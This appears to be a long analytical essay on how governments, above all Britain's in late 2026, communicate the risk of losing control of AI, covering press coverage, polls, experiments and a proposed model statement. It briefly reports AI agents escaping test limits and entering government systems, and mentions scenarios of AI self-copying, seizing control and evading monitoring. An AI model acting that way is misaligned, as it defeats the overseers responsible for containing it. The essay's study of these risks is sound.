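The directors' caveats began to disappear within hours. After reading out the first extract, Burnham said that the prospect of AI improving itself without people "has come a lot closer in recent months". In the transcript these are his own words, but The Straits Times, in a Reuters report, attributed them to the institute. In the press release, Burnham said that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point", a sentence with no caveat. But he told the committee "We're at the tipping point", as quoted in ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The next day, Woollacott's headline, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (2026), included the word "soon", although the extracts Burnham had read out contained no date.

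The sequence resembles the chains in Jagiello and Hills's experiment, in which balanced messages about nuclear power became more negative as people passed them on. Nobody in the sequence said anything outrageous, but someone who saw only the headline would have learned that loss of control might be near without learning that the experts behind the warning were highly uncertain. As with the British leaflets about mobile phones, far more people probably heard about the letter from the news than read it.

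Burnham's account of a recent cyber attack also became firmer in a news report. Hackers had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline the week before. His office wrote that investigations were continuing but that the speed and nature of the attack suggested that AI tools had enabled it. ABC News reported that he had "disclosed" that the attack was enabled with AI tools. Burnham also told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

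That figure was his most concrete evidence that something had changed, but it concerned a different danger. Criminals who use AI to attack a ministry still control the AI. Burnham may have made a speculative risk seem better established than it is by mentioning the attacks and the institute's letter in the same answer. The two dangers are related, since an AI system that evaded its operators might attack computers in similar ways, but the number of criminal attacks is weak evidence of how likely that is.

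### "Not to alarm anybody"

Burnham told the committee he was not saying this "to alarm anybody, or to create a sense that all is doom". Sunak had said in 2023 that he did not want to be alarmist, and Oliver Dowden and the head of MI5 had been similarly defensive about their own warnings.

Sunak's version was more useful because he told people how worried to be. Burnham described only his intentions, so a listener who wanted to know whether to worry had to weigh that assurance against his other remarks, including "a line in the sand" and "hugely significant developments". He also said he had taken "considerable advice" before speaking. Some people might have inferred that he knew more than he was saying, particularly since he had spoken privately to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier.

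His office put the letter online about ten minutes after its press release, which gave people some reason not to suspect a secret. He also credited Sunak, a political opponent, with founding the institute. If party cues affect opinion on AI as they do on climate change, crediting him may have made the warning easier for Conservative voters to accept.

No experiment appears to have tested whether it helps for officials to say they do not mean to alarm anyone. Saying so might calm people, or it might alert them to a reason for alarm. Sandman and Lanard argue that officials cannot give a serious warning without frightening some people, and would probably advise them to stop promising that they can.

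### The United States

Under President Donald Trump, American officials have talked about AI mainly as a race with China. Vice-President JD Vance said in Paris in February 2025 that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". In September 2026 Trump dismissed fears of human extinction from AI as a "hoax". The same month he posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to ABC News.

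Trump and Burnham disagreed about the danger and gave people different reasons to believe them. Burnham published an assessment that critics could read and dispute, while Trump asked people to trust his competence.

Other parts of the administration have been less dismissive. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 said that the inner workings of the most advanced systems were poorly understood, which made their behaviour hard to predict, and proposed evaluating them for national security risks. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the White House announced a framework for such evaluations in August 2026 but did not publish it. According to the Cabinet Office, the British institute was testing the latest models by October, after working with developers and the US government.

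In early December, the National Security Agency and two other federal bodies issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cyber security. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #197* that the government and several large technology companies were urging a rapid move to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. This official warning called for a specific action, though the danger is narrower than losing control of AI.

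A government that publicly dismisses a danger while its officials privately test for it resembles British ministers during the BSE crisis. If something went badly wrong, the unpublished testing framework would show what had worried officials. The comparison is imperfect because the officials may have been testing for cyber attacks and weapons rather than extinction. They may also have had good reasons for secrecy, such as preventing companies from training their models to pass the tests.

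There is little evidence that Trump has since moved towards the British position. Burnham told MPs that people at the AI companies were worried about the lack of guardrails, "to use President Trump's phrase". But Trump had mocked the idea in his September post, and ABC News reported as late as 30 November that he had dismissed the need for international guardrails. The American counterpart of the AI Security Institute also receives less money, about $10 million a year, or roughly an eighth of the British budget.

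### The European Union and China

The EU and China have acknowledged loss of control mostly in legal and technical documents. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the experts' statement on extinction in a speech in September 2023, several weeks before Sunak did. The preamble to the EU's AI Act of 2024 lists "unintended issues of control" among the possible dangers of the most capable models, along with models copying themselves or training other models. A code of practice published in 2025 defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act requires developers to assess and reduce serious risks from their most capable models.

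The Chinese government's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for AI always to remain under human control. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a Chinese standards committee published in September 2024, went further and described a future risk that AI might acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. The framework's second version, published a year later, made preventing loss of control a guiding principle.

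These passages are at least as stark as anything British ministers said in 2026, but few citizens will ever read them. Like entries in a risk register, they require no action from the public, and they probably have little effect on trust unless journalists report them. A 2025 Pew Research Center survey in 25 countries found that a median of 53% of people trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Respondents may have been giving their general opinion of each power, so the ranking is weak evidence about how official statements affect trust.

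In September 2026, a group of heads of state also jointly issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Responding for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, Brakel (2026) demanded immediate limits on the use of recursive self-improvement in *We must pressure AI companies*. Campaigners who already think the danger is urgent may judge an official warning mainly by the action that accompanies it.

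### What the polls asked

Many people in Britain were worried about AI before the statements of autumn 2026. In an earlier December poll of 1,287 UK adults, YouGov found that 75% were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity, including 29% who were very concerned, while 20% were not very or not at all concerned. "Eventually" sets no time limit and "a threat" can mean many things, so people with very different expectations could give the same answer.

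Concern about AI appears less widespread when survey questions don't prompt it. When researchers asked British adults to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next 100 years, an estimated 9% mentioned AI, compared with 58% who mentioned climate change and 37% pandemics. Gallup had found a similar gap between prompted and unprompted answers about Y2K, when many people said yes to precautions that hardly any had come up with on their own.

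YouGov returned to the subject in September 2026, when its *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported rising concern after a week of warnings. On 10 September it asked whether AI ending all human life was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect" (*Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human*, 2026). Someone who puts the chance at 2% could choose either answer, since 2% is low for most purposes but very high for extinction. Ipsos (2026) reported the same month that anxiety about technology in Britain had reached a record level.

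About two-thirds of US respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Two days later, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) described a Politico poll on the same question. "Terrified" is a much stronger word than "moderate", because a person can believe that a risk exists without being frightened by it, as many people do about nuclear war.

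Americans' views have also begun to divide along political lines. The share of liberals who worried that AI might end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. This would fit with conservatives taking cues from a president who played down the danger, but liberals may also have grown more hostile to technology companies and their owners for other reasons.

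Polls on trust have mostly asked about companies. On 25 September YouGov asked how confident people were that AI companies could control their models and stop anyone from using them to hack confidential data (*How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence*, 2026). The question combines two abilities, and a respondent might trust a company to keep its agents inside a test environment but not to stop criminals from misusing them. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reported that about three in five Britons said they were not fans of the big AI companies.

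The best figures on trust in government are older and come from the United States. In a Pew survey from August 2024, 62% of US adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. Both questions are mainly about performance, so the answers don't show whether people think officials are honest about the risks.

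Despite public concern about AI, half of Britons still use it every week, according to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*, published in October. This does not show that they dismiss the warnings. A worried person can reasonably keep using AI, because one person giving up a chatbot does almost nothing to reduce the chance that a laboratory will lose control of a future system.

By 5 December 2026 no pollster appeared to have published a survey that asked about Burnham's warning.

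### Why before-and-after comparisons are weak

A new poll would still not show the effect of his statement, because nearly every official warning in 2026 came within weeks of an incident or a warning from someone else.

| 2026 | What British officials said | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| July | – | OpenAI agents escaped their test limits, and 1,386 employees of AI companies signed a public warning |
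| September | Narayan's written statement to Parliament | Evan Hubinger of Anthropic publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction |
| October | New measures and Narayan's speech | YouGov published further findings on concern about AI |
| November | Burnham's warning and the institute's letter | A committee of MPs criticised gaps in the law, and a cyber attack disrupted a large government department |

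*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the statement by employees who build AI systems, described "a real risk" that AI development would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it. The institute's directors wrote something similar four months later. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Martin credited incidents and researchers' warnings with bringing the danger to the centre of public debate.

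Ministers were often responding to these events. Burnham acknowledged that AI posed risks to national security when an opposition leader questioned him in Parliament after Hubinger's warning. *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’* (Ahmed, 2026), published on 28 September, reported an interview with Narayan that also followed talk of extinction. Asked about a former Anthropic researcher's warning, Narayan said that the risks had grown, according to the summary in *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI* (Stan, 2026). When officials speak because people are already worried, polls will show worry rising alongside official statements even if the statements have no effect.

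*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, says that recent incidents have damaged trust in AI. It cites agents that broke out of test environments and got into government systems. The claim is plausible, but if trust in the government's handling of AI also fell, a poll could not show whether people were reacting to the incidents or to ministers' admissions about them.

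Comparing Britain with the United States would help a little. Suppose worry rose by 10 points in Britain during the autumn and by 8 points in the United States, where people read about the same incidents but heard a president dismiss the danger. If the two publics were otherwise alike, the governments' different messages would explain only 2 points. Even then, researchers could not tell whether British warnings had raised worry or American dismissals had lowered it. Asking people whether they had heard of the official statement would also help, since few voters are likely to read a written statement to Parliament.

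### Experiments on AI warnings

Critics often say that warnings about extinction from AI distract people from the harm it is already doing, such as spreading false information or treating job applicants unfairly. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they randomly assigned participants to read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits.

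Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but did not reduce their concern about present harms, which remained the greater worry. This is good evidence that individuals can worry about both. It does not show that ministers, journalists or Parliament can attend to everything at once, since time a committee spends on recursive self-improvement is not available for biased hiring software.

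The result also somewhat supports the view that naming a danger increases worry. It cannot show whether the extra worry was out of proportion to the risk, because there is no agreed estimate of that risk. Hoes and Gilardi measured concern shortly after people read the headlines, and their main results are not about trust in the source.

Studies that question the same people before and after a message are less informative. Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch campaign group, asked Americans and Dutch people to list likely causes of human extinction before and after they read or watched media items about AI. More of them listed AI afterwards, but people are likely to mention a danger they have just read about or watched a video on, so the increase may show little more than that they remembered the items. The 2026 survey at Harvard questioned a self-selected audience,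 which is a poor guide to how a sceptical or uninterested public would respond.

No published experiment appears to have attributed a warning about loss of control to a government and measured trust in that government. Research on other subjects gives conflicting predictions. Van der Bles and colleagues found that admitting uncertainty in words, as the institute's directors did, slightly lowered trust, but Dries and colleagues found that the effect depended on what people already believed. Many Britons were already worried about AI, so the phrase "highly uncertain" may have made the letter less persuasive to them and more persuasive to sceptics.

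The events of 30 November provided almost all the material needed to test directly how official acknowledgement of AI risk affects trust. Researchers could show one group the directors' cautious sentence, another Burnham's "dangerous tipping point" and a third nothing. They could also vary whether the words were attributed to a minister, a government scientist or a company employee. An American version could include Trump's dismissal, since nobody has measured how official reassurance about AI affects trust either.

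## What the evidence implies for government statements on AI

Officials who write about losing control of AI can learn from earlier warnings, but only where the situations are alike. The table compares AI with five precedents on six features that affected how those warnings went.

| | Can anyone compute the probability? | Will a date settle the matter? | Can households do anything? | Does the warner gain by warning? | Does the government also promote the technology? | Can the statement change the danger? |
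|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile phones | No, though long studies narrow it | No | Yes, make shorter calls | A little, through research grants | Yes, it sold the licences | Hardly |
| Asteroids | Yes | Yes | Only once a strike looks likely | A little, through budgets | No technology involved | No |
| Year 2000 problem | Partly, by testing systems | Yes | A little, by storing supplies | Yes, if they sell repairs | Not the faulty part | Yes, through repairs or a rush for cash |
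| Pandemics | Roughly, from past ones | For one outbreak, not for the next | Yes, through hygiene and vaccines | A little, through budgets | No technology involved | Yes, because behaviour affects spread |
| Climate change | For warming, but not for some tipping points | Only for dated forecasts | A little | A little, through research grants | Often, by supporting fossil fuels | Yes, slowly, through emissions |
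| Loss of control of AI | No | No | Almost nothing | Yes, through budgets for testing | Yes | Possibly, for better or worse |

Warnings about AI have none of the advantages that made asteroid warnings easy. Astronomers could calculate the odds of an impact and say roughly when they would have an answer, and they had no industry to protect. AI researchers lack good tools for measuring the safety of advanced AI, and Osborne and Barez (2026), in *Expert Comment*, called for better ones. Ten years without a disaster would not prove the warnings wrong, because one could still happen later.

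The British government's 2023 *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* called AI's opportunities "vast" and said the risks could threaten global stability. Burnham's warning of November 2026 began with healthcare, jobs and growth, according to the Prime Minister's Office. The benefits and risks can both be real, but listeners may still doubt the warning. Mobile phones are the closest precedent for a government that promotes a technology while warning about it, and people in the phone discussion groups doubted official caution because the government had made billions from licences. Other listeners may believe a government more when it warns against its own economic interest. Nobody has tested which reaction is more common. Ministers could at least explain how promoting AI fits with warning about it, for example by naming a use of AI that they would give up for safety.

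The last column of the table is the hardest to fill in for AI. A public warning might push companies to spend more on safety, or it might convince a rival government that self-improving AI is worth racing to build. Attackers as well as defenders could read the December 2026 call for new encryption that Mowshowitz reported, but it gave defenders a specific task. A warning about loss of control can also attract people who would make the risk worse, and it doesn't give those trying to reduce the risk a comparable remedy.

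### What official manuals advise

In its 2017 guideline on communicating risk in health emergencies, the World Health Organization advises authorities to state openly what they know, what they do not know and how uncertain they are, and to recommend actions that people can realistically take. The CDC's crisis communication manual has six principles: be first, be right, be credible, express empathy, promote action and show respect. Being first often conflicts with being right during an outbreak, but a speculative risk usually leaves officials more time to check their facts.

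British intelligence analysts use a "probability yardstick" that gives fixed meanings to words, so that "likely" means roughly 55–75% and "highly unlikely" 10–20%. The IPCC uses a similar scale, but only when the evidence supports a probability. It reports confidence separately, based on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. Neither scale defines "could", the word ministers most often use about AI.

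Health agencies wrote their manuals mainly for emergencies that had already begun, while the institutes and MPs who made proposals about AI in 2026 mostly discussed what companies should disclose and when governments should intervene. Their advice and the earlier cases suggest seven elements for a government statement on AI, each open to objection: the likelihood of the risk and the basis for that estimate, a time frame, the evidence that would change the estimate, an action by the state, something for citizens or firms to do, an independent author, and an acknowledgement that the warning may prove to be a false alarm.

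### Dates and warning signs

In October 2026 Narayan called a major cyber attack on Britain "likely, if not inevitable", as Woollacott reported. He gave no time limit, so he could hardly be wrong. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, was more helpful when it advised Britain to be ready for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years, according to The Straits Times.

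If a government statement on AI risk includes a date, it can look like a failed prediction once that date passes. Several of the best-known failures in climate forecasting were predictions of an extreme event by a particular year. Officials can reduce this risk by explaining that the date marks the end of the period they assessed and is not a prediction of when disaster will strike. They can also announce when they will next revise the estimate, which gives journalists a reason to return to it.

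People also need to know what would change the estimate. In 1976 American officials called the chance of a swine flu pandemic "unknown", so they had no estimate to lower as the evidence weakened. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes setting thresholds for the automated AI research most likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move resources into applying AI or making further automation safer. Officials would first have to define what they were measuring. Jackson asks in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, since companies already use AI to build AI.

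The best argument against relying on such thresholds comes from the AI Security Institute's directors, who warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way" (quoted in Self, 2026, *Burnham*). A government that waits for it may therefore act too late. To act sooner, it would have to use less certain signs, such as the share of a company's research that AI does without direction, and accept more false alarms. It would also depend on companies to report those signs honestly.

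### Something to do

People are more likely to believe a warning about AI when the government acts on it, but Britain cannot control AI alone. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on AI safety but needs the support of the United States and China. If ministers present the Manchester Compact as the remedy and the talks fail, they will have frightened people and then taken away their reason for hope. Ministers should therefore say from the start which measures Britain can take by itself.

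Grave language also leads people to ask why the government isn't doing more. In September more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). A minister can believe in a danger and still reject a particular remedy, but people may reasonably doubt the warning unless the minister explains why other measures fit the danger better.

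On 2 December Narayan advised people to open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience" against cyber attacks, according to *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026). Like the advice before 2000 to store three days' food, this is cheap to follow and would help in many kinds of failure. Firms had received more demanding advice in April, when Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *AI cyber threats*, wrote to business leaders about AI models that could find weaknesses in computer systems. According to the journalist Tom Quinn, the ministers told firms to adopt official guidance and use the National Cyber Security Centre's services.

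These are remedies for cyber attacks, but a second bank account does nothing to keep an AI system under human control. If officials attach such advice to a warning about loss of control, people may misunderstand which danger the warning is about, or suspect that the government expects banks to fail. Research on frightening messages favours offering an action that works, but households have no such action against loss of control. It would be more honest to tell them so and to recommend general preparations separately. Nobody knows whether that admission would make people deny the danger or leave it to the government.

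### Independent authors and false alarms

People have less reason to suspect a warning if its author gains nothing from it. The AI Security Institute employs specialists, but de Zoete and Burnikell run it as a research organisation within a government department. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advised the previous prime minister, Keir Starmer, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In September, Parliament's Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to de Zoete that it had asked for a meeting almost two months earlier and that the request had not been confirmed until that week.

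Fully independent authors may not see unreleased models or confidential incident reports. Most people who do see them work for the companies or the government. Several independent authors might also contradict one another, and open disagreement among scientists can lower their credibility more than giving an error range does. As a compromise, the institute could write the assessment and outside reviewers could publish their objections alongside it.

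NASA made its asteroid warning easier to withdraw by saying in advance that it would probably do so. An equivalent notice about AI would have two serious weaknesses: officials who say the harm may never happen can't be proved wrong, and listeners may take the notice as permission to ignore them. The government could reduce the first problem by putting numbers on many risks and publishing how its estimates turn out. If its analysts give 20 different events a 10% chance each, about two should happen. Nobody can check a single AI estimate this way, but the public could see whether the people who made it had a good record. An experiment could test whether the notice makes people pay less attention.

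### Numbers or words?

The case against stating a likelihood is strongest for the kind of risk that AI poses. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can count past accidents and an astronomer can apply the laws of motion, but a forecaster of AI catastrophe can do neither and can only report a personal judgement. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, also disputes the scenario itself. It compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects the picture of a superintelligent separate species.

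Forecasters' answers support the complaint about reliability. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, Ezra Karger and colleagues asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events. In a related survey of the public, answers depended so much on how the question was asked that they can hardly be treated as measurements. The median chance of extinction from any cause was about 5% when people answered in percentages, but about 1 in 15 million when others answered in odds after seeing examples of rare events.

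The estimates differ just as widely on the British risk register's scale. If the risk is spread evenly over time, the superforecasters' figure comes to about 0.02% over five years, which would fall in the lowest likelihood band. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade comes to at least 5%, the band that officials gave a severe pandemic. An official who presented one number from this range as fact would be taking a side in the disagreement.

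A number can also sound more exact than its author intends. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He had been chief scientist at the AI Security Institute, so his figure is likely to carry weight. He said he was "not claiming precision" and meant to show that basic questions about AI remained open, but a headline can report the 50% without that explanation.

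Describing a risk in words leaves its probability unclear, because readers supply their own numbers. In 1951 American intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked his colleagues what odds they had had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. They had all agreed on the wording without realising that they disagreed about the odds, and their readers could not see the disagreement either.

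Describing a risk only in words may also damage trust more later than giving a number. In the volcano experiments, experts who had given a figure or a range kept more credibility than those who had said only "unlikely". But those participants had no reason to think the numbers were guesses. If a journalist discovered that an official estimate of AI risk came from a show of hands, the number might reduce trust in the government more than the word "could" would have. No experiment seems to have tested how people react when they learn that a number was a guess, so the evidence for using numbers in statements about AI is weaker than it first appears.

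How precisely officials need to estimate the risk depends on the decision. Suppose, in an invented example, that a catastrophe would do 1,000 times as much harm as a testing programme costs, and that the programme would halve its likelihood. The programme is then worth its cost if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.2%. A long pause in AI development that also halved the likelihood but cost 100 times as much would be worthwhile only above 20%. The superforecasters' 0.38%, the specialists' 3% and Irving's 50% would all justify the testing programme, but only Irving's would justify the pause, and he does call for one.

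A very rough range can therefore be enough for cheap precautions, but the dispute over numbers matters a great deal for expensive ones. This favours publishing a range, provided that officials attribute it to the people who made it, show how much their answers vary and why, and report confidence separately, as the IPCC does. If the specialists refuse to give numbers, officials can still say which precautions they think the danger justifies and which it does not. People would learn more from that about how seriously the government takes the danger than from the word "could".

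### Scoring the November conclusion

The AI Security Institute's directors told Burnham that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain", that AI could outpace human oversight and control on the current course. The table shows the score for that sentence alone, with half a point for an element it partly supplies.

| Element | What the conclusion offers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood with its basis | "Could", with no range | 0 |
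| Time frame | None | 0 |
| What would change the estimate | "On the current course" implies that a change of course would help | ½ |
| Action by the state | None | 0 |
| Action for citizens or firms | None | 0 |
| Independent author | Specialists, but inside a government department | ½ |
| Notice of a possible false alarm | "Highly uncertain", without saying that the danger may never appear | ½ |

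A total of 1½ out of 7 is too harsh on the directors. They were briefing a prime minister, and announcing the government's measures was his job, which he did the next day. The equal weights are also arbitrary. The scores don't count the directors' most candid admission, elsewhere in the letter, about the limits of current safety techniques. A statement could contain all seven elements and still mislead people if it left out those limits.

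The letter also included the institute's measurements of the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone. As Woollacott reported, that length had been doubling every eight months, and by February it was doubling in under five. Doubling every eight months multiplies the length by about 2.8 in a year, compared with about 5.3 for doubling every five months. Readers can compare these figures with the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of tests. But skill at hacking is not the same as a tendency to escape control, so estimating the probability of escape from this trend requires further assumptions. The institute's May 2026 report on whether AI will become harder to oversee addresses that danger more directly.

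### A fuller version

The following statement is an illustration. Apart from the institute's measurement of cyber tasks, its estimates, dates and commitments are invented.

> AI could become too capable for people to oversee and control. We asked 40 specialists, half of them outside government, how likely this is to cause serious harm in Britain by the end of 2031. Most thought it unlikely. Their answers were mostly between 1% and 30%, and the middle answer was 6%. We have low confidence in these judgements because nothing like this has happened before. In our tests, the length of the cyber tasks that AI can complete alone has been doubling in less than five months. We would raise our estimate if AI began to direct most of a company's research, or if AI agents repeatedly evaded monitoring. We would lower it if independent tests showed that safety techniques still worked on much more capable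 systems, but we have no reliable evidence yet that they will. The government will test new models before release and publish serious incidents within a week, but it cannot remove the danger without agreement from other countries. Households can do nothing about this danger. Firms that run AI agents should limit what those agents can reach and report near misses. If no serious harm occurs by 2031, that will not prove either that our precautions worked or that they were unnecessary. We will publish a new estimate, with outside reviewers' objections, in June 2027.

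This version would score at least 6½, with the only doubt being whether its author is independent enough, but it is several times longer than the sentence Burnham read out, and few people would read all of it. Journalists would probably report the 30%, just as many reported the worst-case figure of 65,000 swine flu deaths. The institute could make that less likely by putting the middle estimate in the first sentence, though specialists who think 6% is far too low would then accuse it of falsely reassuring the public. The government would also have to keep its promise to publish incidents within a week, including those at its own institute.
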